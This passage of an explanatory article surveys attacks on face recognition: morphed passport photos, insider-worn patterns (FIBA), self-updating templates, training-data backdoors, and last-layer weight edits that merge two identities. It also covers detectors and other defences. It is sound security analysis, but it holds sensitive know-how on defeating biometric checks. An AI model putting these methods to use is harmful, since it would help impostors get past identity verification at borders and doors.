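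Paik and colleagues did not attack any real deployment, and they tested image files without a liveness check. Someone at a door would still have to present the artificial face as a picture or a mask. The master faces for Amazon's service looked like white men but also matched women and people of other ethnic groups, so a guard might notice the mismatch. Strict limits on attempts reduce the risk. Paik and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the scores that services return, which would make the crowded regions harder to find.

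Access to scores did not always help. Paik and colleagues also made master faces using their own model and tested them on Amazon's service, with five attempts at an FMR of one in 10,000. These faces did slightly worse than random faces on the first set of photographs (0.039% against 0.049%) but better on the second (0.189% against 0.055%), where they also beat the faces tailored to Amazon (0.158%). A better way of choosing caps therefore explains part of the improvement over the early master faces, and noisy scores would not remove all of that improvement.

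### One passport photo for two people

An impostor who controls the reference image doesn't need to alter the image compared with it. Where passport applicants supply their own photos, someone can submit a morph, a picture blended from two or more faces. If the agency accepts it, two people can use the same genuine passport. Ngan and Grother write that morphing tools are widely available and require little expertise. Nobody knows how common morphs are, and traditional border and immigration checks uncovered the known cases.

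We assume that the morph's embedding lies halfway between those of the two people. Strangers' embeddings are typically at about right angles, so the halfway point is about 45 degrees from each and scores about 0.71 against both. That is just enough to pass the threshold of 0.70 from the example with Anna and Ben, and two people who look alike would score higher. With k strangers, all at right angles to each other, the best shared point scores 1/√k against each of them. This is 0.58 for three people and 0.32 for ten, both below the threshold, so one photo cannot match that many strangers. An earlier attack's results fit this pattern. It used several attackers' faces to design a disguise for the enrolled person, and Chen and colleagues report that its success fell to nearly zero with ten attackers.

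Better face recognition has not solved the problem. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, an ongoing evaluation, measures how often a morph matches both people in it when the FMR is set to one in 10,000. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports a 2026 talk in which Mei Ngan compared algorithms from five leading developers over seven years. The algorithms had become much better at recognising people, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all. This makes sense, because a morph contains features of both people. Ngan hopes that algorithms able to tell twins apart would also reject morphs.

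Agencies can use separate morph detectors in the meantime. A single-image detector checks only the suspect photo for traces of blending, such as odd edges around the irises or nostrils. Ngan and Grother report that these detectors work well on morphs from software they were trained on and often very poorly on other morphs. Retouching the photo, or printing and scanning it, can also remove the traces. A differential detector compares the suspect photo with one known to be genuine, such as a live picture from a border gate. Its accuracy is more consistent because it considers identity as well as image flaws.

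According to Biometric Update, one of the leading differential detectors catches about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photos. If morphs are rare, most of its alarms will be false. For example, if one traveller in 10,000 had a morphed passport, then among a million travellers the detector would catch 72 of the 100 morphs but also flag about 10,000 honest people, so only about one alarm in 140 would be correct. Ngan therefore suggests running detectors in the background at first and investigating flagged cases afterwards. NIST's comparison table uses a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.3%.

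Ngan and Grother advise agencies to choose the threshold based on the risk and how many cases their staff can investigate. They note that adding a morph detector to automated border gates causes more honest travellers to be turned away. An operator might compensate by making the face matcher less strict, which would let in more ordinary impostors. Another option is to skip morph detection for passports from countries that take the photos themselves.

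When a detector flags a photo, the guidance recommends checks that do not rely on the same software:

- Examiners look for moles, scars or ear shapes that appear in only one of the two photos, and for editing software named in the file's metadata.
- If the passport also stores fingerprints or iris images, officers compare those with the traveller, because agencies usually collect them in person.
- At a renewal, the agency searches for the new photo in its own database. A genuine photo should return the applicant's old pictures with very high scores, while a morph may return two different people, both with somewhat lower scores.
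- At the border, officers take a second, better live photo. If the two live photos match each other well but both score unusually low against a recent passport, the passport photo may be a morph.

None of these signs is conclusive, because ageing, injury, surgery and poor image quality also lower similarity scores. Ngan and Grother therefore consider prevention one of the most effective defences. Prevention means that a trusted attendant takes the photo in person or a vetted photographer sends it directly to the agency. This takes time and requires applicants to travel, which is one reason agencies accept other photos.

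### An insider who enrols with a pattern

FIBA, an attack by Chen and colleagues, gets around the limit on how many people can share one reference. An employee or student enrols while wearing a printed pattern around the eyes, and anyone who later wears the same pattern can pass as that person. The designer of the pattern does not need photos of the later users, and the insider could sell copies to strangers.

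FIBA works because recognition models rely heavily on a small part of the face. When Chen and colleagues covered the eyes and nose in photos of different people, the similarity scores rose sharply. Covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. FIBA replaces the most distinctive region with the same strong pattern in both pictures, which brings their embeddings closer together. Impersonation is harder with an ordinary adversarial patch, which has to make the wearer resemble a bare face. On one model and one set of photos, the ordinary patch succeeded in 0.2% of cases and FIBA in 98%.

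Chen and colleagues tested five commercial services. In the physical tests, five volunteers enrolled with printed patterns and five others tried to pass as each of them, for a total of 25 pairs.

| Service | Edited image files | Printed patterns, also worn at enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 100% | 24 of 25 |
| Face++ | 100% | 24 of 25 |
| Alibaba | 99.6% | 14 of 25 |
| Tencent | 42.7% | 8 of 25 |
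| Huawei | 18.6% | 2 of 25 |

They also tried three access devices with liveness detection. Attackers, who could adjust the pattern up to three times, succeeded in all 25 pairs on a Hikvision device, 13 on one from SenseTime and 5 on one from MoreDian. When the attackers also wore face masks, which the devices were said to support, all three devices accepted them every time. The mask hid most of what remained of the wearer's own face, leaving little but the pattern for the model to process.

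These are the strongest physical results against commercial products among the attacks in this section, but they come from only ten volunteers. The products may also have changed, because the Alibaba service's version number suggests that it dated from December 2019. The weakness is more severe in some vendors' products than in others.

The attack needs a dishonest insider and an enrolment process that accepts a partly covered face. In a survey by Chen and colleagues, users of face recognition said supervision during enrolment was rare, and some systems let people upload their own photos. A supervisor would prevent the attack by asking the insider to remove the pattern. If nobody does, the door log will show the insider's name whenever somebody uses the pattern, which gives investigators a starting point but also gives the insider an alibi.

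FIBA resembles a backdoor, with the pattern as its trigger, but the model is unaltered, so inspecting the weights for tampering would find nothing. Chen and colleagues tried to make a model more resistant by fine-tuning it to separate faces that shared a disturbance. The similarity between attackers and the insider fell at first, but then accuracy on ordinary faces collapsed and the similarity rose again. They advise looking for patches at enrolment, making people take off face masks, and requiring a second factor such as a PIN.

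### Templates that update themselves

Faces change, so some systems add new pictures to a person's stored template after a successful login. Lovisotto and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this to move the template gradually towards their own face.

Suppose a system accepts any picture within 45 degrees of a stored picture of Anna and then stores the new one too. It rejects a stranger whose face is 90 degrees away. If the stranger manages to present a disguised face exactly halfway between the two, the system accepts it and adds it to Anna's template. The stranger's bare face is now 45 degrees from a stored picture, so the system accepts it without a disguise. Anna notices nothing, because her own pictures are still stored and the system still accepts her.

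In practice, the attacker cannot place an embedding so precisely and does not know exactly where the boundary lies. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore simulated a series of patterned glasses, each moving the template a little further. The attacker had one photo of the victim and physical access to the camera, but no access to the stored template. They tested 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims, and counted an attack as successful once the system accepted at least half of the attacker's undisguised pictures. Attackers who knew the model succeeded in over 70% of cases after fewer than ten injected pictures. With only a substitute model, the success rate was about 15%.

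These rates come from loose thresholds. Lovisotto and colleagues set each threshold where false matches and false non-matches were equally common, at rates between 0.9% and 3.0%. A phone or gate with an FMR of one in a million would give the attacker much less room for each step. The simulated system also stored every picture it accepted. A real one can require a closer match for an update than for a login, or ask for a PIN first, as Windows Hello does. Limits on failed attempts also help, because an attacker who misjudges a step gets rejected.

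Lovisotto and colleagues also proposed a detector that checks the direction of each update, because an attacker's pictures keep shifting the template the same way, while pictures of the real user tend to scatter around it. The detector caught over 99% of attacks after two injected pictures. However, changes such as ageing can also shift a template steadily in one direction. When the detector was set so that the rates of missed attacks and false alarms were equal, each was between 7% and 14%. Some legitimate updates would therefore trigger an alarm, but the system could ask for a PIN before storing the picture instead of locking the user out.

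## Backdoors planted through training data

FIBA works on a model that has not been tampered with, but its pattern has to cover much of the area around the eyes. An attacker who can also alter the model's training images may need only a small patch or an ordinary pair of glasses. Altering training data to plant a backdoor is called poisoning, and the pattern or object that later activates the backdoor is called its trigger.

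Attackers have an opportunity because many companies buy labelled photos, pay someone else to train their model, or start from a model that is already trained. Le Roux and colleagues treat each of these suppliers as a possible route for an attack. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers a smaller breach, in which one member of the team that collects the data is dishonest.

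### How mislabelled pictures teach a trigger

Suppose the training data include a woman called Clara. An attacker adds the same coloured patch to photos of many other people and labels them as Clara. Training then moves these photos towards Clara's centre on the sphere. The photos show different faces and share only the patch, so the network can place them there only by reacting to the patch. Nearly all the other pictures have correct labels, so the network still places faces without the patch near the right person's centre.

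A few altered pictures can have a large effect, because training changes the network mostly in response to pictures with a high loss. For example, consider a network trained with the ArcFace loss on 85,000 people that has already learned to recognise Ben. If an ordinary photo of Ben is 30 degrees from his own centre and 90 degrees from everyone else's, its loss is practically zero. If the same photo is given a patch and labelled as Clara, its loss is about 86, because it is still 30 degrees from Ben's centre and 90 degrees from Clara's. Real training data also contain difficult genuine photos, so the contrast is less extreme in practice.

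Ordinary accuracy tests reveal little about a backdoor because they use photos without the trigger. Le Roux and colleagues poisoned MobileFaceNet, a small feature extractor, and it scored 99.5% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, against 99.6% for the clean version. On a harder test, at a false match rate of one in 10,000, the backdoored version missed 20.1% of genuine matches and the clean one 15.3%. With GhostFaceNet, another extractor, the backdoored version missed fewer than the clean one (26.3% against 30.7%). A change of this size would give an operator no particular reason to suspect tampering.

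*FIDA* (2026) proposes makeup or a changed eyebrow shape, instead of an object, as the trigger for models trained without identity labels, on the grounds that they look natural and survive the camera's image processing.

### Who can pass as whom

Researchers distinguish three types of backdoor that lead to impersonation:

| Type | Who can pass | As whom |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | One impostor | One victim, chosen before training |
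| All-to-one | Anyone with the trigger | An insider who enrolled with the trigger |
| Master key | One person, or anyone with the trigger | Everyone who is enrolled |

An all-to-one backdoor needs an insider when the system is open-set, because such a system discards the names used in training. The patch still sends every face to the same region of the sphere, but if Clara isn't in the gallery, no stored face is there to match. As with FIBA, an insider provides one by enrolling while wearing the pattern that others will wear later.

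The attacker does not need an insider if the people in the training data are also the people in the gallery, as can happen when an employer fine-tunes a model on photos of its own staff. Patched photos labelled as Anna would then train the model to place faces with the trigger near Anna's centre, and her genuine enrolled photo should already be close to it. The open-set experiments described below do not test this case because they train and test on different people, but the older experiments on classifiers suggest that the attack would work.

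### From fixed lists of names to open sets

In one experiment with a face classifier, Chen, Liu and colleagues made five slightly altered copies of one person's photo, labelled them with another person's name and added them to about 600,000 training pictures. In all ten repetitions, the trained model identified the original photo, and new variations of it, as the second person every time. Its accuracy on ordinary photos stayed between 97.5% and 97.9%, compared with 97.8% for a model trained without the altered copies.

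This was a one-to-one backdoor. A version meant to let anyone pass used glasses as the trigger, and 57 altered pictures gave it a success rate of around 90%. Other glasses did not work at all. Another test used photos of five people wearing real glasses, taken from five angles. Each run trained on photos of four of the people and tested on the fifth. With sunglasses, two of the five people succeeded from every angle after 40 poisoned pictures, while the other three did not reach 100% even with 200. Reading glasses were less reliable.

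Starting from a clean pre-trained model did not prevent the attack. When the researchers retrained only the last layer, five pictures were still enough for the one-to-one backdoor, and 230 pictures with sunglasses gave a success rate of 93%. A simple filter that discarded the most unusual 5% of the training pictures removed none of the poisoned ones.

In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) tried to make one person match everybody, including people who enrolled after the attack. They used a network that takes two faces and estimates the probability that they show the same person. In a small share of the training pairs, they replaced one face with a photo of one of the researchers and labelled the pair as a match. They then tested whether each researcher could pass as 5,749 people from Labeled Faces in the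 Wild, using new photos of that researcher taken with different cameras and lighting.

| Poisoned pairs | Success on one attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6–1.8% | 1.5–2.7% |
| 1% | 56–79% | 84–86% |
| 3% | 85–98% | 99% |

The result depends heavily on the design of this network. Guo and colleagues controlled the whole training process, and the backdoor was in the final layers, which compared the two faces. Modern systems have no such layers because they compare embeddings with a fixed formula, cosine similarity.

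With that formula, a face that matches everyone is almost impossible unless the model is useless. Suppose one face p scores at least t against every person in the gallery, and m is the average of their embeddings. Then p · m is at least t too. Because p has length 1, m must be at least t long. The squared length of m is the average score over all pairs in the gallery, so in a large gallery:

average score between two different people ≥ t²

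For a master face to match everyone at a threshold of 0.70, two strangers would have to score 0.49 on average, instead of the usual score of around 0. Anyone who tested the model would see that it could barely tell people apart. A master face can still match a minority of the gallery, because that doesn't require strangers to score so high on average.

The experiments by Le Roux and colleagues agree with the geometry. They tried to plant master-face backdoors in modern extractors by adding a trigger to random photos and shuffling the names, or by changing the training loss. The success rate never exceeded 15.2%, and it was highest for models that had learned ordinary faces poorly. Shuffling the names instead produced an all-to-one backdoor, in which strangers who both carried the trigger matched each other in at least 95% of cases.

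It had been unclear whether all-to-one backdoors would work on open-set systems. In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found that methods developed for classifiers performed poorly on these systems. They got a backdoor to work by adding a term to the training loss, which requires the attacker to control the training itself. Le Roux and colleagues then showed that poisoned data alone were enough. The two results are compatible because a classifier with a short list of names tends to make a bad open-set extractor with or without a trigger, while Le Roux and colleagues fine-tuned full-size extractors on a very large dataset with the usual losses.

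### How much poison is needed

In most of their tests on extractors, Le Roux and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training pictures by altering and relabelling them. All five extractors learned the all-to-one backdoor, with success rates at or near 100%. The researchers then poisoned a smaller share of the pictures for one extractor, MobileFaceNet, using a small patch as the trigger. The ranges cover seven sets of test photos, and the last column shows how often a poisoned picture came up during training, which processed 1,024 pictures at a time.

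| Share of training pictures poisoned | Attack success rate | Poisoned pictures per batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 51 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.005 | 99.9–100% | 5 |
| 0.001 | 96.1–99.3% | 1 |
| 0.0005 | 99.5–100% | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.4–4.2% | 0.1 |

The attack worked almost perfectly with one poisoned picture in 2,000 and failed with one in 10,000. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that when most batches contain no poison, the model forgets the trigger before it appears again. The cut-off would then depend on the batch size and other training settings, so one in 10,000 is not a safe level for everyone. The classifier that learned to react to glasses needed only 57 poisoned pictures out of 600,000, also about one in 10,000.

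In this training set of 5.8 million photos, a share of 0.0005 is roughly 2,900 pictures under one name, while the average person has 68. A data supplier could add that many, but anyone who counted the photos per person would easily notice them. This is one reason Le Roux and colleagues recommend limiting the number of pictures per identity. In an operator's own set of 100,000 photos, the same share would be only 50 pictures. Nobody has established that the curve holds for such a small set, but the backdoored extractors in this study started out clean and acquired the backdoor through fine-tuning.

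Much of the attack's strength comes from wrong labels. Le Roux and colleagues also tried adding the trigger only to correctly labeled photos of one person. A small patch then succeeded in at most 14% of cases, and a faint pattern across the whole face succeeded in 6% to 84%, depending on the extractor and the test photos. A large pattern like FIBA's still reached 100% on the only extractor they tested it on. Checking that every photo shows the person named on its label would therefore stop the easiest version of the attack, but not all versions.

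### Getting through the whole system

A backdoor in the extractor works only if the face reaches the extractor. Most earlier studies tested one model in isolation, whereas Le Roux and colleagues built 20 complete systems by combining two detectors, two liveness models and five extractors. They ran 15 attack scenarios: four on the detector, four on the liveness model, six on the extractor, and FIBA. They compromised at most one model at a time. The test photos showed 256 people, and the researchers added the triggers to the image files before the detector processed them.

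To measure the result, they multiplied the shares that get through each step:

survival rate = share of faces detected × share that pass the liveness check × share of pairs that match

Take an extractor with an all-to-one backdoor whose trigger is a faint wave pattern across the whole face. The detector found 94.2% of the faces with this pattern, the liveness model accepted 79.4% of those, and 95.3% of the remaining pairs of strangers matched:

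0.942 × 0.794 × 0.953 = 0.71

A small patch did much worse, even though the extractor had learned it slightly better. The liveness model rejected about four out of five faces with the patch, so the survival rate fell to 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978 = 0.20.

The formula counts detection and liveness only once, although both the insider and the impostor have to pass them. If each had only one attempt, and the outcomes were independent, the rates would be 53% for the wave pattern and 4% for the patch. The higher figures are for an impostor's attempt after the insider has enrolled, which may be fair because an insider can often try again.

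This table shows the results for one detector and one extractor, MobileFaceNet, with each of the two liveness models, AENet and MobileNetV2.

| Compromised model | Trigger | Survival with AENet | Survival with MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Wave pattern across the face | 71% | 68% |
| Extractor | Small patch | 20% | 21% |
| Liveness model | Wave pattern across the face | 83% | 80% |
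| Liveness model | Glasses | 53% | 40% |
| Liveness model | Small patch | 1% | 2% |
| Detector (shifts landmarks) | Wave pattern across the face | 93% | 1% |
| Detector (invents a face) | Square with a wave pattern | 72% | 74% |
| None (FIBA) | Large printed-style pattern | 24% | 26% |

The headline figure of 71% is weaker evidence of the backdoor's effect than it seems. A clean extractor already matched 90% of strangers who shared the wave pattern, though that test used pictures of spoofed faces instead of live ones. The backdoor therefore added little on this extractor. It made a real difference for the small patch, where 98% of pairs matched with the backdoor, compared with about 4% in a run where the extractor failed to learn the trigger.

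That 4% also shows the threshold was loose. In the same run, the extractor wrongly rejected 4.0% of genuine pairs, so the two kinds of error were about equally common. A passport gate with an FMR of one in a million has a far stricter threshold, and the survival rates there could be lower. On the most accurate extractor in the study, IRSE50, the wave pattern had a survival rate of only 36% with the same detector and AENet.

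Le Roux and colleagues also added a model that rejects poor-quality face images, as some systems do. The survival rate for the wave pattern fell to 30%, but for the small patch it rose from 20% to 51%. The filter removed only about 10% of the faces with the patch, so it cannot alone explain that rise. The test probably differed from the others in some other way, so it is weak evidence about the effect of quality checks.

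### One bad detector or liveness model

A backdoor in the face detector can affect the outcome of recognition even though the detector does not decide who anyone is, as Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection*. Their detector examines 16,800 candidate positions in a picture and outputs 15 numbers for each: four for the box around the face, one for its confidence that a face is there, and ten for the positions of five landmarks. Poisoned training data can corrupt the confidence score, so that the detector reports a face wherever it finds the trigger. It can also corrupt the landmarks. When the detectors were tested in isolation, attacks on the confidence score succeeded in up to 99.3% of cases and attacks on the landmarks in up to 99.6%. The backdoored detectors still found ordinary faces as reliably as clean detectors did.

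Invented faces allow impersonation if the insider enrols the pattern instead of a face and the impostor later shows the same pattern. The extractor correctly gives the two nearly identical pictures similar embeddings. A supervisor at enrolment would notice that the enrolled "person" is a piece of paper.

A less obvious backdoor shifts the facial landmarks. In the system tests, the poisoned data taught the detector to rotate the landmarks by 30 degrees when the trigger was present, so the alignment step produced a crooked face. The later models handled crooked faces badly because they had been trained on properly aligned ones. AENet accepted 97.6% of the crooked faces with the wave pattern as live, and the clean extractor matched 98.3% of the remaining pairs. Across the five extractors, the survival rate ranged from 83% to 94%.

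MobileNetV2 accepted only 1.6% of the same faces, which cut the survival rate to about 1% with every extractor. A compromised detector can therefore undermine the models after it, but a different liveness model may stop the attack almost completely. An operator cannot tell whether a liveness model will do so from its ordinary error rates. Both liveness models were clean, and MobileNetV2 stopped almost all the crooked faces despite having a slightly higher equal error rate than AENet (4.5% versus 2.8%).

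A backdoor in the liveness model is more worrying, because it can remove the need for an insider. The poisoned training data contain spoofed faces, such as printed photos, with a trigger added and the label changed to "live". Tested on their own, the backdoored liveness models accepted 99.9% to 100% of spoofs with the trigger. An impostor could then hold up a photo of Anna that carries the trigger, and a clean extractor would match it to her genuine enrolled face.

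The survival rates in the table count matches between two different people who both carry the trigger, so they do not measure this attack. Multiplying the rates for the separate steps gives a rough estimate of its success. In the complete system, the detector found 99.3% of the spoofed faces with a small patch, the backdoored AENet accepted 43.3% of those, and the extractor recognised 96.7% of ordinary genuine pairs. If the patch did not disturb the match, about 42% of attempts would succeed. The table lists the same patch with a survival rate of 1%, which would badly mislead an operator worried about photo spoofs.

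The fall from nearly 100% to 43% shows how much cropping and resizing can damage a trigger. A more elaborate pattern, optimised for the liveness model, got only 7% of spoofs accepted in the complete system. The researchers tested fairly simple liveness models because the best industrial ones and their training data are private, so commercial products may behave differently. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) also notes that research on poisoning these models remains limited.

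### Tests with real objects

Le Roux and colleagues also tried a physical trigger, a beige sticky note held next to the face. They poisoned MobileFaceNet with cut-out photos of the note, and the backdoor worked every time in edited image files. For the physical test, they photographed ten people nine times over two days and ran the pictures through a complete system with a clean detector and AENet.

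When both pictures came from the same day, about 70% of attempts still worked. When they came from different days, the rate dropped to about 20%, which the researchers attribute to changes such as lighting. Both figures are approximate, since each day provided only a little over 50 pairs and the same ten people appeared in all of them. The note also stopped working when a hand covered two of its edges or someone crossed it out with a pen.

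The lower figure is more relevant to a building with face recognition at the door, because an insider usually enrols once and an impostor arrives days or months later. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, an impostor would get in within three attempts about half the time. The real chance is probably lower, because attempts at the same door on the same evening share the same lighting.

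In tests of printed triggers, the detector reliably mistook a printed pattern for a face. When the insider had enrolled with the pattern and the impostor presented the same one, the survival rate was above 95%. The landmarks, however, flickered between the correct and shifted positions, and the researchers did not calculate a survival rate for them.

### How likely is such an attack?

An all-to-one attack on an open-set system works only if someone poisons the training data, an insider enrols with the trigger, and an impostor later presents the trigger successfully. The person who poisons the data must also know, or guess, where the model will be used. An insider who only wants to let one stranger into an office has easier options, such as holding the door open.

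Even a group with an insider may gain little from poisoning. In the complete systems, FIBA's survival rate was slightly higher than that of a backdoored extractor with a small patch, and FIBA requires no access to the training data. Poisoning mainly allows a smaller, less noticeable trigger, which could matter where a guard is watching the door or an attacker wants many people to use the same false identity for a long time.

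Backdoors are more serious in two situations. If an operator retrains on photos of the people it will later recognise, poisoned pictures can target an enrolled person directly, and five were enough in the classifier experiment. If the liveness model is compromised, an attacker may need only a photo of the victim. Supervised enrolment would not help in either case, because nobody has to enrol with a trigger. A poisoned model from a popular supplier would also expose all its customers at once, although each attack would still need someone at the camera.

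It is unclear whether anyone has used such a backdoor outside a laboratory. Le Roux and colleagues do not report a case, and in all the experiments described here, researchers attacked models they had trained themselves. That is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because neither the door log nor an ordinary accuracy test would reveal an all-to-one backdoor. Few people are in a position to look for one. Unnervik (2024), in a thesis on backdoors in face recognition, found that detection research had paid little or no attention to open-set models. Some defences exist, including early identity pruning during training and model pairing during use.

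## Merging two identities by editing the model's weights

The backdoors in the previous section are added during training, and most need someone to show the camera a trigger. Zehavi and colleagues found a way to make a finished model confuse two chosen people without further training or a trigger. The attacker uses photos of the two people to edit the weights of the model's last layer once. The impostor can then show the camera a bare face, so neither a liveness check nor a search for patches will detect the attack.

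The method, called Weight Surgery, assumes that the attacker can edit the model file but cannot influence the training data, does not know the operator's threshold, and has no photos of anyone except their targets. The attacker also does not know who will be in the gallery, but the impostor can pass as Anna even if she enrols later with a photo the attacker has never seen.

### How the edit works

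The last layer of a feature extractor produces the embedding by multiplying the output of the earlier layers by a table of weights. This is a linear operation, and two linear operations in a row can always be combined into one. An attacker can therefore apply a linear change to every embedding by editing the weights in that table, without changing the model's size or adding a layer.

The change removes one direction from the space. If u is an arrow of length 1 in that direction, each embedding v becomes

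v′ = v − (v · u) u

This subtracts the part of v that points along u, so two points that differed only along u end up in the same place.

Take a space of three dimensions in which Anna's centre is at (1, 0, 0), the impostor's is at (0, 1, 0) and a colleague's is at (0, 0, 1). They are all at right angles and score 0 against each other. Anna and the impostor differ in the direction (1, −1, 0). Removing it has the same effect as replacing the first two numbers with their average:

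| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 0, 0) | (½, ½, 0) |
| Impostor | (0, 1, 0) | (½, ½, 0) |
| Colleague | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

Anna and the impostor now score 1 against each other. The colleague has not moved and still scores 0 against both.

Real photos scatter around a person's centre, and this causes a problem for the attacker. The merged point is only 0.71 from the origin instead of 1, while the scatter stays the same size. Suppose two photos of Anna used to score 0.77. In a space with many dimensions, this means that about 77% of each photo's squared length lies along her centre and the other 23% is scatter. The edit halves the first part, so the score falls to

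0.385 / (0.385 + 0.23) = 0.63

At a threshold of 0.70, the system would reject Anna, and she would probably complain. Zehavi and colleagues solve this by also stretching the space by a factor of about √2 in the direction that Anna and the impostor share. The merged point moves out to (0.71, 0.71, 0), and Anna's two photos score 0.77 again. A photo of Anna and a photo of the impostor also score 0.77, because both people now have the same centre. Stretching further would make the two match more reliably but distort the space more for everyone else.

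To shatter a person, so that the model no longer recognises them, the attacker removes the direction of that person's centre. Suppose two photos of Anna are at (0.96, 0.28, 0) and (0.96, 0, 0.28), where they score 0.92. Setting the first number to 0 moves them to (0, 0.28, 0) and (0, 0, 0.28), which are at right angles and score 0. The removed direction contained everything the two photos had in common, so only the scatter, the differences between them, is left. In this three-dimensional example, the first photo would now point at the impostor's old position, but when 511 directions remain, the scatter will rarely point at any particular person.

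### Why other people are barely affected

Losing one direction out of three flattens the whole space. With 512 dimensions, the average face has only 1/512 of its squared length, or 0.2%, in any given direction. Zehavi and colleagues derive what this does to two photos of a bystander. If they scored s before the edit, their new score is about

1 − (1 − s) × 512/511

so a score of 0.77 drops to 0.7695. An operator would not notice.

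The formula applies to people who don't particularly resemble the targets. The same geometry implies that the edit affects Anna's lookalikes more. If Ben scores 0.64 against Anna and 0 against the impostor, he scores about 0.64 against both after the edit. At a threshold of 0.60, the impostor could pass as Ben too. The edit would completely merge an identical twin of Anna's with the impostor.

### Results on FaceNet

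Zehavi and colleagues tested the attack on two versions of FaceNet, a feature extractor published in 2015. The versions were trained on different public photo sets, VGGFace2 and CASIA-WebFace. The targets were celebrities. The researchers used 90% of each celebrity's photos to calculate the edit and the rest to test it, and they repeated every experiment 100 times. They measured accuracy on everyone else with 6,000 pairs of photos from Labeled Faces in the Wild. In half of the pairs, both photos showed the same person.

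In the best-known result, the version trained on VGGFace2 matched photos of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person in 98.47% of cases after the edit. The rates for three other unlikely pairs, including Rihanna and Jeff Bezos, were 98.1% to 98.5%. The paper's first version reported only 91.51% for Freeman and Johansson, according to the abstract that Schneier (2023) quotes in *Manipulating Weights in Face-Recognition AI Systems*.

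When the researchers shattered ten celebrities one at a time, the model failed to match two photos of the same celebrity in 97.0% to 98.3% of cases. Accuracy on other people fell by less than 0.05 percentage points (three pairs out of 6,000) in most experiments with a single edit, and never by more than 0.19 points.

Merging Freeman and Johansson is a striking example but not an especially hard test, because the feature vectors of people who look very different tend to be at right angles, as in the toy example. The success rate was lower for randomly chosen pairs and depended heavily on the test set. The table includes a harder set, SLLFW, in which the pairs of different people look alike.

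| Training data | Test pairs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after a merge | Merging succeeds | Shattering succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | Standard | 99.35% | 99.30% | 94.8% | 97.4% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Standard | 98.30% | 98.33% | 89.7% | 97.7% |
| VGGFace2 | Lookalikes | 94.85% | 94.66% | 77.5% | 99.5% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Lookalikes | 92.75% | 92.74% | 67.5% | 99.5% |

The threshold explains the difference. The researchers always chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy, and separating lookalikes takes a stricter one, which makes merging harder and shattering easier. At the stricter setting, the edited VGGFace2 model failed to merge its targets in 22.5% of cases. Its overall accuracy implies that it rejected at most about 11% of genuine pairs. A strict threshold therefore seems to reduce merging more than it reduces genuine matches. A passport gate with a false match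 rate (FMR) of one in a million uses an even stricter threshold, which Zehavi and colleagues did not test.

The choice of celebrities may also have made merging look more effective than it is. The researchers expected famous people to be hard to shatter, because public training sets contain many photos of them and the network should recognise them easily. But this probably makes them easier to merge, since their photos form tight clusters that are easier to place on top of each other. An ordinary employee's photos are likely to scatter more.

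### Several edits in one model

Different attackers can edit the same model without knowing about each other. When Zehavi and colleagues shattered all ten celebrities in one model, no success rate fell by more than 1.01 percentage points, and accuracy on other people fell from 99.35% to 98.87%. When they merged the four celebrity pairs in one model, accuracy was 98.98% and each merge still worked in 97.9% to 99.1% of cases.

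Merging many pairs does eventually make the model less accurate on other people. Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026), in *WIP*, a working draft on detecting the attack, repeated it on FaceNet and merged 40 pairs in a single model. Accuracy on other people fell from 99.8% to 89.8%. Shattering 40 people lowered it by only about three percentage points.

The ten-point drop is larger than simple geometry predicts. If faces used all 512 directions equally, removing 40 would lower a bystander's score only from 0.77 to 0.75. If they mostly used 100 directions, the score would fall to about 0.62. The drop therefore suggests that faces occupy far fewer than 512 directions, although the repeated stretching may also contribute. Any operator who tested the model would notice a loss this large, but an attacker who wants to get one person past one gate needs only a single merge.

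### How an edited model could reach an operator

The security writer Schneier called this "a weird attack" because it requires access to the inside of the system. As with poisoning, a supplier may have that access, and so may an intruder on the server that holds the model file.

Khan and colleagues describe a common way to adapt a network, in which a third party fine-tunes the last layer of a public model on private data and releases the result. Zehavi and colleagues point out that their edit could pass for this kind of fine-tuning, because it also changes only the last layer. The supplier can truthfully say that the edited model performs as well as the original on standard tests.

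The usual protection for files is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single number. It works well if the operator installs exactly the file that the developer published. But legitimate fine-tuning also changes the hash, which leaves the operator with nothing to compare the new one with. Khan and colleagues add that an attacker could time the edit to coincide with a scheduled update. Even when a hash differs unexpectedly, the operator learns only that the file has changed, not whose identity is affected.

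The edit resembles fine-tuning, except that removing a direction lowers the rank of the weight matrix. An auditor can check for the lower rank, but an attacker can disguise it.

Khan and colleagues propose a check that runs while the system is in use. The edit leaves the earlier layers untouched, so their outputs still distinguish Anna from the impostor. The check compares each pair of photos twice, once using the output of a deep earlier layer and once using the final embeddings, and raises an alarm if the two results differ strongly. It needs only 64 pairs of photos of the same person and 64 pairs of different people to learn which distances are normal, and it does not need a clean copy of the model.

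The researchers tested the check on 1,000 edited models, each with one merged pair of people. It caught 95.6% of the merged comparisons with false alarms on 0.1% of ordinary ones, and 92.5% with false alarms on 0.01%. A gate that handles 10,000 travellers a day would get about ten false alarms a day at the first setting and one at the second, which seems manageable. The check works less well if the two merged people look alike, because the earlier layers may not separate them clearly either. An impostor who can choose whom to impersonate might well choose a lookalike. The check may also fail if the attacker changes the earlier layers.

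### Does the attack work on newer models?

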